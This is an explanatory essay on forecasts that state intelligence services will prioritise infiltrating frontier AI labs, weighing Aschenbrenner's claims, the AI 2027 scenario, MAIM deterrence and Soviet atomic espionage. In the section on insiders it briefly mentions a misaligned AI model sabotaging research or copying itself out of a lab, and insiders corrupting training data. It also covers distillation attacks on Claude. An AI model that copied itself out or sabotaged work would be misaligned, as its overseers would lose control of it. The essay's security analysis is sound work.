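# How Spy Agencies May Shift Priorities to AGI, and What They May Spend on Infiltrating AI Labs

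## The claim and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and since at least 2019 writers on AI security have predicted that foreign states will try to steal their work. The strongest form of the forecast is that once rival governments conclude that AGI is near and strategically decisive, their intelligence services will make these companies their top targets and spend heavily on getting people inside them. Most of the writing is about China's services and American companies, with Russia, Iran and North Korea as further suspects, though the reasoning would apply to any state that feared falling behind.

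"Frontier labs" is the usual name for the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The forecast about them is a chain of six claims:

1. AGI would give the state that controls it a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. The leaders of rival states come to believe this, and to believe that AGI is near.
3. Their intelligence services move the frontier labs to the top of the list that determines where officers and money go.
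4. Spending on the labs as a target rises steeply.
5. Part of the money goes on people with access to a lab.
6. The labs, which are commercial companies, cannot resist an effort of that size.

The first claim need not be true for states to spy on the labs. Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim (2022) pointed out in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that states' perceptions are what matter. A government that wrongly thinks AGI is decisive will still spy on the labs, while one that misses a real advantage has less reason to. The steps in the middle of the chain do not necessarily follow from one another. Leaders who come to believe in AGI could put the money into their own data centres and leave the intelligence budget unchanged. A spy service could give the labs higher priority by reassigning existing officers, at little new cost, or it could spend billions on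 the labs and put nearly all of it into hacking.

The claim that the labs' defences are weak can be true today regardless of what any foreign government believes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, says the labs face state threats that no company can handle alone. Several of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security.

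### Where the forecast comes from

An early version of the claim appeared in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post by Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They expected leading AI projects to attract increasingly sophisticated and well-resourced cyberattacks from states and others, and described this as a common view among people who had studied AGI strategy for several years.

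In May 2022, Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Heim, a researcher in AI governance, took the idea further on the same forum. They thought it quite likely that states would increasingly target organisations developing AGI, because AI has near-term military uses, the labs hold valuable intellectual property, and the idea that AGI matters strategically is already circulating. They noted that militaries and intelligence agencies can read the same arguments that persuaded people worried about AI risk. But they thought that if states do not see AGI as a strategic technology, perhaps because it looks too distant, spies who want strategic AI might not target AGI labs.

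Both posts are mainly about hacking. Ladish and Heim wrote that people are usually the weak point of an information system and that background checks are essential, but neither post forecasts a campaign to plant or recruit staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a larger prediction in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expected America's adversaries to "wake up to AGI" within a few years, after which "AI will become the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". He predicted that China would devote billions of dollars and thousands of employees to infiltrating AI labs.

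In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used "infiltrate" loosely, for an effort that could include hacking, threats to employees and even special-forces raids. He never estimated what share of the billions would be spent on people. He also didn't think the shift had already happened, and judged that the Chinese leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet".

### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, on which GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different taxonomy of mental abilities, arguing that the field still lacks a clear account of what general intelligence is and how to test for it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president,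 Greg Brockman, said that people could eventually see it as the start of AGI, as Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Governments may therefore never get a clear signal that AGI has arrived. Their leaders will have to judge for themselves, and two governments looking at the same models could conclude that it has arrived years apart from each other.

Recognition means that a government's leaders conclude that AGI is near and strategically decisive, and act on that belief. Ordinary commercial interest in AI is different and much more common. A state may subsidise AI firms, court researchers and even sponsor the theft of trade secrets simply because AI is a valuable industry. Of the three motives that Ladish and Heim listed, only the belief in AGI's strategic importance amounts to recognition. The difference should affect how much a state will spend and risk. A service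 collecting commercial secrets has to weigh an AI lab against targets in every other industry on its list, and a public scandal may do more harm than the secrets are worth. An intelligence service has far less reason to hold back if its leaders think the balance of power is at stake.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a government believes AGI would be a decisive weapon or just wants a strong software industry, because either kind of government might well recruit foreign scientists and threaten to retaliate against limits on its AI models. China has recently done both. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, and The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes recruiting the world's best scientists as a national priority. China has also warned of "countermeasures" if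 the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

A spy would mainly want two things from an AI lab, its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file that holds them and enough chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research institute RAND, calls them the crown jewels of an AI organisation because they condense its investment in data, algorithms and computing power. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab train better models, or train them more cheaply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that labs increasingly keep such methods to themselves for commercial reasons, and that protecting them is probably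 more neglected than protecting weights.

The distinction between weights and methods matters for a forecast about people. An insider can remember a method and pass it on, but stealing weights requires moving a very large file out of a computer system, which defenders can watch for. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough, yet thousands across the labs had access to the most important secrets in 2024. A good method also keeps its value for later training runs, whereas weights go out of date with the next model.

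An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's premises, systems or knowledge, including contractors. A recruited insider knowingly works for a foreign intelligence service. Infiltration means placing a person inside an organisation, or recruiting one who is already there. An employee who steals code to found a company is an insider, but no service has infiltrated the employer. An employee who falls for a fraudulent email has not been recruited, even if a foreign service sent it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also treats a misaligned AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the lab as a distinct form of insider threat, but the espionage forecast covers only human insiders.

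A remote hacker must get through a company's defences from outside, while an infiltrator works from inside. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, explains that insiders start with valid credentials and some familiarity with the systems, and that they are well placed to corrupt training data. An infiltrator could therefore damage a rival's model as well as copy it. Attackers often combine the two methods, since an insider can give outside hackers a way in.

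### Four ways to get a lab's knowledge

Infiltration competes with other methods, some of them legal.

- Intrusion into the lab's computers. Attackers break in from outside, directly or through a supplier, and take whatever files they can reach, possibly including weights.
- Insiders. Someone with authorised access passes on files or know-how, or uses the access to do damage.
- Distillation. This means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of its ability without stealing its weights. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges; the company's complaint is that three Chinese labs did it to Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.
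- Open hiring. A competitor offers a lab's researchers better jobs, and they bring their experience with them. Confidentiality agreements can protect specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that they do not stop general expertise from spreading as people change employers.

Neither distillation nor open hiring requires an intelligence service. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). Knowing about distillation falls well short of directing it, so the allegation is weak evidence of how highly China's spies prioritize AI. Hiring is even more ambiguous. Aschenbrenner repeated a story from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner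 of TikTok, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model. If true, that was ordinary recruitment. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described a growing number of AI researchers going back to China, which can also be explained without an intelligence service.

An early objection to this line of thought rests on these alternatives. A reader of Ladish and Heim's post agreed that stopping state attackers is extremely hard, but doubted that it mattered much, because researchers get very little of the research that advances AI through espionage. That objection was strong in 2022, when labs still published a good deal. It has weakened as labs have stopped publishing, and distillation gives a rival only part of what a lab knows.

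### AI in December 2026

The gap between labs' internal and public models has become important to the forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. In one public example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. The models are also doing a growing share of the labs' own research. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, and had no plans to release it, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI expects to have automated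 researchers by 2028. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as labs approach that point, a model's value lies increasingly in the research it does inside the company, and that rival states have strong incentives to acquire it or to stop the other side from having it.

Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query. If labs keep their best models internal, a rival who wants them must break in, use insiders or hire lab staff, which should make people with access more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. However, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that an internal model would be no easier for an outsider to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

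### Why the evidence is indirect

Intelligence services classify their target lists and most of their budgets, so direct proof that one of them had made AI labs its top priority would probably have to come from a leak, a defector or an archive that opens decades from now. A successful infiltrator stays hidden, and a lab that finds one has commercial reasons not to disclose it. Labs also know only part of the threat, because they lack the classified intelligence that governments hold.

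The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that most state attacks never come to light, since most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appear in public disclosures. Although his comparison concerns hacking, and being listed as a target doesn't prove a breach, it suggests that public records are a poor measure of how much states attempt. Still, anyone who treats the absence of cases as a sign of skilled spying can never be proved wrong, so the forecast has to rest on evidence that could have come out differently.

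Published arguments and scenarios give reasons why states might act, but little else. The history of earlier technologies, especially the atomic bomb, is better evidence because it records what governments did once they believed a foreign project was decisive. Official threat assessments, budgets and reorganisations are the best available evidence of present priorities, at least for the states that publish them. Cost estimates can put rough bounds on what an operation against a lab would cost, but they do not show that anyone has paid for one. Court cases and disclosed incidents involve real people and real secrets, but they are heavily biased towards people who got caught. Studies of past insiders help show whether screening would stop a recruited employee. The labs' security, hiring and vetting show how much a foreign service would have to overcome.

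## Strategic arguments and published scenarios

### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would devote billions of dollars and thousands of employees to infiltrating AI labs rests mostly on premises about technology. In *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, every year. A separate RAND report on algorithmic insights gives about the same rate for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. If this rate continued while the labs built ever larger data centres, he thought AGI could arrive around 2027. He predicted that AI systems would then take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The country that had it, he argued, would dominate militarily.

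His argument about espionage also depended on theft being possible, and he thought the labs protected their weights and secrets about as well as a startup would. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the most secure of them, had rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4 for protecting weights. Participants in a later discussion of AI and cyber risk, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), said that security at many labs was still closer to that of a university or a startup.

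Aschenbrenner argued that labs needed to protect algorithmic secrets years before they needed to protect weights, mainly because GPT-4's weights would be obsolete by the time AGI arrived, while researchers were already inventing the methods that would lead to it. The methods he had in mind were reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error) and training on data that models generate themselves. Labs were trying these because they were running out of internet text to train on, a limit he called the "data wall". China could not overcome this limit with more chips alone. He valued the secrets at the equivalent of a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas American export controls on chips, by his guess, raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold.

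The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner on the day the essays came out (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). Aschenbrenner repeated almost word for word his forecast that the Chinese effort would take "billions of dollars, thousands of people" and everything that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), could bring to bear. In neither the essays nor the interview did he give a source for the figures or a period over which China would spend the money. He also didn't say whether the thousands would be officers in Beijing, hackers or people inside the labs. The figures are best read as his sense of the scale of a top-priority Chinese operation. They also apply only after leaders realise that superintelligence will decide national power, since he gives them in the interview after a long description of that realisation.

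Patel doubted that the secrets were worth so much. If progress depends on the intuition of a few exceptional researchers, he argued, stealing the code won't capture it, and if the key idea is very simple, Chinese researchers should be able to think of it themselves. Aschenbrenner replied that a breakthrough combines a basic approach that is quick to explain, many details that make it work, and underlying engineering know-how that China would acquire on its own. Patel asked why China could work out the engineering but not the reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner said, "I don't know," and cited the German atomic project, which chose the wrong material for its reactors partly because Enrico Fermi had kept a measurement secret. This is a good example of a secret that mattered a great deal, but one case doesn't show how often that happens.

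Events since then support Patel on this point. Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. Seven months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that it had trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and described the method. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek got the method from a spy.

Patel also argued that several groups tend to make the same invention at about the same time, so stealing one saves only a few months. Aschenbrenner answered that even six months could be decisive once AI is speeding up its own development. Much of the case for an enormous spying effort depends on this claim. If AI keeps improving at an ordinary pace, a rival who steals a six-month advantage gains commercially. If AI research accelerates tenfold, six months could bring several years of progress at the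 ordinary pace, and a government might pay almost anything for it.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns similar premises into a scenario with dates. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher.

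In AI 2027, China's General Secretary commits to the AI race in mid-2026 because he fears falling further behind, not in response to any single American breakthrough. Export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies, but he gives in to hawks who warn that China can no longer ignore the race. He starts to nationalise AI research and directs most new chips to a single secure site, while the intelligence agencies redouble their efforts to steal OpenBrain's weights.

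By then Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, passing on algorithmic secrets. In this scenario, recognition leads China to seek the model weights too, a theft that will take hackers and insiders working together and may succeed only once. China's leaders debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The company notices at once. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which have little effect, and both sides move forces around Taiwan.

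By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. But the theft has helped less than that suggests, because DeepCent has too few chips to make full use of the stolen model and is moving at half OpenBrain's pace. The scenario projects that the gap will widen again. Russia's intelligence services try to steal the same model but fail because they started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. They do steal some algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to a country without a serious AGI project.

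In a supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many OpenBrain employees would have access to a substantial share of the company's most valuable recent secrets, and how many of those employees would be leaking the secrets to China, willingly or under coercion.

| Date | Employees with access | Leaking to China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 |
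| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 |

The rate starts at 0.5%, Dean's rough figure for spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and doubles by 2026 as governments pay more attention to AI. The company then locks down and lets AI do more of the research, so fewer people need access. Dean also drew on two polls at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. In January 2025, about ten participants gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen the researchers to avoid this. They gave a 32% chance for a Chinese project.

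If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, 51% implies a rate of about one in 280, a little below Dean's starting rate. It is mildly reassuring that the estimates roughly agree, but they are still guesses by a handful of people who work on AI security and probably worry about it more than most. The public has no way to check whether any lab had 20 compromised employees in December 2026.

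Dean expected secrets to be much harder to protect than weights, partly because they are so much smaller. The supplement says a thief would have to move a million times less data, but its own figures, one kilobyte for secrets and two terabytes for weights, imply a ratio of about two billion. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful and called the secrets "defensible", since trading firms manage to keep theirs even though an hour's conversation could give them away.

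### How the forecasts have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Their expected dates moved later, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

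The largest revision came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down. They expect that if a lab trains such a system soon, China could probably steal the training method, and possibly the weights.

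Most other forecasters were too cautious about AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most, along with the general public. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The premise that AGI could come soon therefore looks stronger than it did in 2024, but these comparisons don't test predictions about how spy agencies would respond.

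The scenario's one checkable political prediction was that China would begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. In July 2026, commentators in *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion of Chinese AI policy, still treated full nationalisation as one of three possible futures. If the shift is delayed in line with the slower technical progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured, it would begin between about December 2026 and March 2027. The predicted shift was late, but it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

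A scenario of this kind is useful for finding out what a forecast depends on. To describe events month by month, writers have to decide when the spies must already be in place, or what a stolen model is worth to a country short of chips, and readers can then disagree with a particular step. It is much less useful as a source of probabilities. Vivid detail makes a story more persuasive, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen in sequence, each with an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the full sequence has a 33% chance. The exercises behind *AI 2027* don't solve this problem either, because people playing China in a war game can only act on what they think China would do.

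### Spying as part of deterrence

Aschenbrenner wanted to keep foreign spies out entirely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a world in which some of them help maintain stability. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence faces two bad outcomes. The rival may lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome could threaten the state's survival, so it has reason to threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could involve covertly degrading training runs or, at the extreme, attacking data centres. If every major power can make that threat, none can safely rush to build superintelligence.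 The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

The threat works only if states know how far their rivals have got. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose detecting dangerous projects through espionage, and they list surveillance of rival projects among the hard problems of deterrence. Satellites can find a large data centre and give some idea of the power it uses, but they can't show whether a new training method has worked. An intelligence service would need access to a lab's communications or a source among its staff to learn that. The paper's proposals for protecting weights are correspondingly modest. Their stated purpose is to keep the weights from rogue actors such as terrorists and small pariah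 states, which is much easier than keeping them from the MSS.

Some spying might therefore make the rivalry safer. A government that has to guess how close its rival is to superintelligence may assume the worst and attack, but if it knows the rival is two years away, it can wait. Even a state that is ahead has this reason to infiltrate labs, so the United States would want sources in Chinese ones. An intelligence service might value an employee who knows the research schedule as highly as one who can access the model weights.

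But a lab that discovers a spy can't tell whether the spy came to watch, steal or prepare sabotage, because the same access would allow all three. Its government will probably assume the worst. States that rely on spying for deterrence could also lose their sources when they need them most. In Dean's estimates, the number of people with access to the key secrets falls from 2,000 to 100 during 2027, as AI takes over the research. In *AI 2027*, China loses its last source in August, a month before OpenBrain has an AI better at AI research than any human.

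Sabotage may also be too difficult for the theory to hold. The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. Dean estimated that by December 2027 sabotage would slow the Chinese project by 40% and the American one by only 5%, which is too little to block a rival's project. Bombing a data centre would do far more, but threatening to do so means threatening war, and the rival may not believe the threat.

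Aschenbrenner proposed almost the reverse of MAIM. He told Patel that a close race would tempt the side that was behind to strike first, so he wanted the United States to lock down its labs, build a lead that both sides could see, and then offer China a deal. He and Hendrycks's group agree that a surprise breakthrough would be dangerous. They disagree about whether it is safer for a rival to be able to see into the labs and interfere, or to be so far behind that it has to negotiate. The case for MAIM is stronger if the American lead is likely to be small or short-lived.

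### Whether the argument feeds the race

Some critics think such writing helps cause the contest it predicts. Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. Someone presents an issue as a threat to national survival, and if the audience accepts this, measures that would normally look extreme become acceptable. Patel raised a similar concern when he asked why humanity should approach superintelligence "from a hawkish, competitive perspective" instead of first trying to cooperate.

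Aschenbrenner replied that he was mostly describing what would happen, and that in an ideal world everyone would cooperate. He thought an agreement to slow down on the verge of AGI would be unstable, because a side that broke it could win with a three-month head start. Yet in the same interview he said he probably wouldn't be discussing lab security if the labs could resist ordinary economic espionage, since he "wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more". That concedes part of the critics' point, because it implies that public arguments can change what a rival believes. Such arguments also spread quickly. Less than a day after the release of *AI 2027*, a Chinese technology outlet published an edited summary that left out the parts about China.

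In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, treats distillation, theft and sabotage as one coordinated campaign backed by China's security apparatus, and urges the US government to "go on offense". If Washington did so, Chinese officials would have a new reason to want sources in American labs, whatever they thought of AGI.

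The securitisation critique is persuasive about the speed and intensity of the rivalry, but less so about why states spy at all. States stole commercial technology long before anyone wrote about an AGI race, and the models' abilities are public, so silence would not hide their importance for long. The critics' case also doesn't require anyone to give up on agreements. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom wrote *AI 2027*, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and in July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a further scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The critique is also an odd objection to the forecast, because if talk of a decisive weapon spreads, states should recognise AGI's importance sooner and spend sooner.

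### How quickly capability becomes power

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But an army or ministry that acquires a highly capable model still has to reorganise its work around it, train people and decide what to trust. If they are right, a lead of a year or two in AI may never become the kind of military advantage that Aschenbrenner described, and a government that pays billions for stolen weights may get little use from them.

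*AI 2027* partly supports them, despite its much faster timetable, since DeepCent steals an excellent model and still lags because it has too few chips. Aschenbrenner answered that adoption will get easier. He told Patel that today's models take a lot of work to fit into a business, but that before most companies have done that work, AI will be able to join them as a remote employee would, taking instructions and attending meetings. Armies are probably slower to reorganise than software firms. Hacking is an exception, because an intelligence service could within days start using a model that finds software flaws, with almost no change to the rest of the state.

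The argument about institutions is therefore a stronger guide to what stolen AI would be worth than to whether states will try to steal it. The argument would reduce spying only if leaders accepted it, and they may not.

### What China's leaders want

A third objection is that China's leaders want AI mainly for economic uses and have little interest in AGI. Patel asked why a slightly better office assistant would lead a 60-year-old party official to divert a country's electricity to data centres. Aschenbrenner had no evidence that anyone in Beijing had made that decision, and said the timing was a key uncertainty.

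The best recent evidence for the objection is China's commitment to open source, which Xi Jinping made at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, in what ChinaTalk's host called his biggest speech on AI yet. A government that saw AGI as a decisive weapon would hardly encourage its companies to publish model weights for Americans to download. The ChinaTalk panel was unsure that the commitment would last, and wondered whether the speech was "just another Davos address", meaning rhetoric for a foreign audience. Xi also referred to the salt and iron debates of 81 BC, when the Han court argued over state monopolies, which suggests that he was thinking about how much of the industry the state should control.

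Openness also fits the opposite theory. Dean pointed out that a country behind the frontier has little to lose by sharing, since its discoveries won't help the leader much and its own companies learn from one another. On that view, China would stop its labs from sharing only once they caught up. Both theories therefore predict openness now, and their predictions differ only after that point. If a Chinese lab reached the frontier and Beijing still let it publish the weights, that would be strong evidence against recognition. Beijing might instead block the release because of AGI, but fear of criminals using the model would explain that decision just as well.

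One scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how such a choice might arise. The Chinese company Zhipu openly releases a model that turns out to match Anthropic's Mythos model at finding unknown software flaws, and specialists rush to warn policymakers in China and the United States. China's leaders would then learn what AI can do from a Chinese product rather than from spies or American essays. They might well respond first by controlling their own labs. They would also have less need to steal from other countries' labs, at least until the next American advance.

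Even leaders who care only about applications would want better models, and might order the theft of methods that make models cheaper. If the objection is correct, spy agencies would probably carry out steady industrial spying, and the all-out effort would be much less likely.

### A sudden shift or a gradual one

Aschenbrenner compared governments' recognition of AGI to their response to COVID in early 2020. In February, cases were visibly growing exponentially, but most governments carried on as normal, then shut down whole countries within weeks. He expected more people to take AI seriously with each new generation of models, until governments reacted all at once.

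COVID may be a misleading comparison, because it filled hospitals everywhere within weeks and leaders could count the dead. With AI, leaders see a series of impressive products, a good deal of marketing, and advisers who disagree. *AI 2027* is more realistic about this than its chapter title "China Wakes Up" suggests, because its American officials recognize AI's importance gradually. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities in February 2027, most officials still underestimate it in May, and the White House feels the full force of what is happening only in August. Intelligence agencies would also have competing duties. China's would still have to protect the party's rule and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, so Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI would become the top priority of "every intelligence agency in the world" is hard to believe.

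If intelligence services suddenly recognise AGI's importance, the result should be a jump in budgets and perhaps a new agency or a visible reorganisation. If recognition comes gradually, services will move a few officers at a time, and even insiders may struggle to say when AI labs became the main target.

The difference also affects what the money can buy. A government can expand a hacking operation fairly quickly, but getting a trusted employee into the right team at a lab may take years. The fictional Russians fail because they start too late. If Dean is roughly right, the number of useful people to recruit will also fall by 85% within months of the labs taking the threat seriously. A service that waits until its leaders are convinced may have billions to spend and hardly anyone left to recruit. The services with the best chance would be those that had built up access slowly, on ordinary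 budgets, while AI was still one industrial target among many.

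## Historical precedents and what espionage gained

Governments have often put one subject ahead of almost all others, and in a few cases public records show what their intelligence services did before and after. Soviet spies sought the secrets of the atomic bomb in the 1940s and Western technology more broadly in the 1970s and 1980s. American agencies shifted their focus to counterterrorism after September 11, 2001, and the CIA shifted towards China from 2021. The American cases had little to do with stealing technology, but their spending is much better documented.

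### Soviet atomic espionage

Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American talk of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army created the organisation that ran the Manhattan Project. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, names John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official, as the likely source, though Cairncross later denied it. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to warn Stalin after noticing that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. AI labs that stop publishing their methods give foreign governments the same kind of clue.

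Stalin's first response was small. In 1943 his government gave the physicist Igor Kurchatov a laboratory, which still had fewer than a hundred staff a year later. Stalin began a crash programme only after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, and gave it priority for labour and materials. By 1950 the CIA believed that several hundred thousand people were working on the project, most of them mining uranium.

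The best spies had been in place for years by then. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working in Britain, volunteered to spy for Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and later joined the British scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all spied out of communist conviction, and none of them knew about the other two. According to OSTI, most of the atomic spies whose motives are known also volunteered, and did not do it for money.

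George Koval came closest to being a planted agent, but he got inside the project by luck. He was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his family in the 1930s. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army drafted him in 1943 and, unaware of his GRU training, assigned him to the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the bomb's trigger. The public learned about him only in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

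Soviet intelligence did badly when Moscow picked the targets. It codenamed the subject ENORMOZ ("enormous") and pressed its officers in America to find sources. According to an oral history from Voices of the Manhattan Project, the officers never successfully contacted any of the people Moscow had first named, and for a couple of years most of what Moscow knew came from Britain. In 1943 American counterintelligence officers spotted approaches to physicists at Berkeley and had some of the physicists drafted so the army could move them to other work. One Soviet source turned down a job offer at Los Alamos for family reasons. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never identified the person.

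The Manhattan Project's security staff handled more than 1,000 investigations of subversion, over 1,500 leaks, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. These figures are from the project's declassified official history, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In one case, investigators traced a series of alarming sermons about uranium 235 to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. FAS reported that a page of the history released later credits many of the agents with unsurpassed "skill and ingenuity". Yet the security staff caught none of Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Koval during the war. An AI lab's security team could likewise investigate hundreds of cases and still miss the few spies who do the most harm.

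Soviet access to the American bomb project was shrinking just as Stalin came to want the bomb most. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in Canada, and soon afterwards the courier Elizabeth Bentley told the FBI what she knew, so Moscow suspended much of its American network. Greenglass left the army in March 1946. His handlers urged him to study at the University of Chicago as a way back into atomic research and offered to pay his tuition, but the university rejected him. Fuchs kept passing secrets intermittently from Britain. There is no public figure for the cost of the spying, but the enormous spending on the bomb after Hiroshima went to Soviet mines, reactors and laboratories.

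Espionage probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, according to OSTI, which draws on the work of historians including David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*. The device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was almost identical in design to the one the United States had tested four years earlier. Any such estimate includes a guess about how fast Soviet physicists would have worked alone. They were also short of uranium. Yuli Khariton, the chief weapons designer, later recalled Kurchatov saying that uranium seized in Germany had saved about a year, nearly as much time as espionage is estimated to have saved. A shortage of chips could similarly limit the value of stolen model weights.

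Germany also tried to build a large spy network in the United States during the war. The Americans caught most of its agents quickly, and none of them got into the Manhattan Project. Soviet intelligence did better mainly because it could draw on many American and British sympathisers, some of them physicists, whom it did not need to pay.

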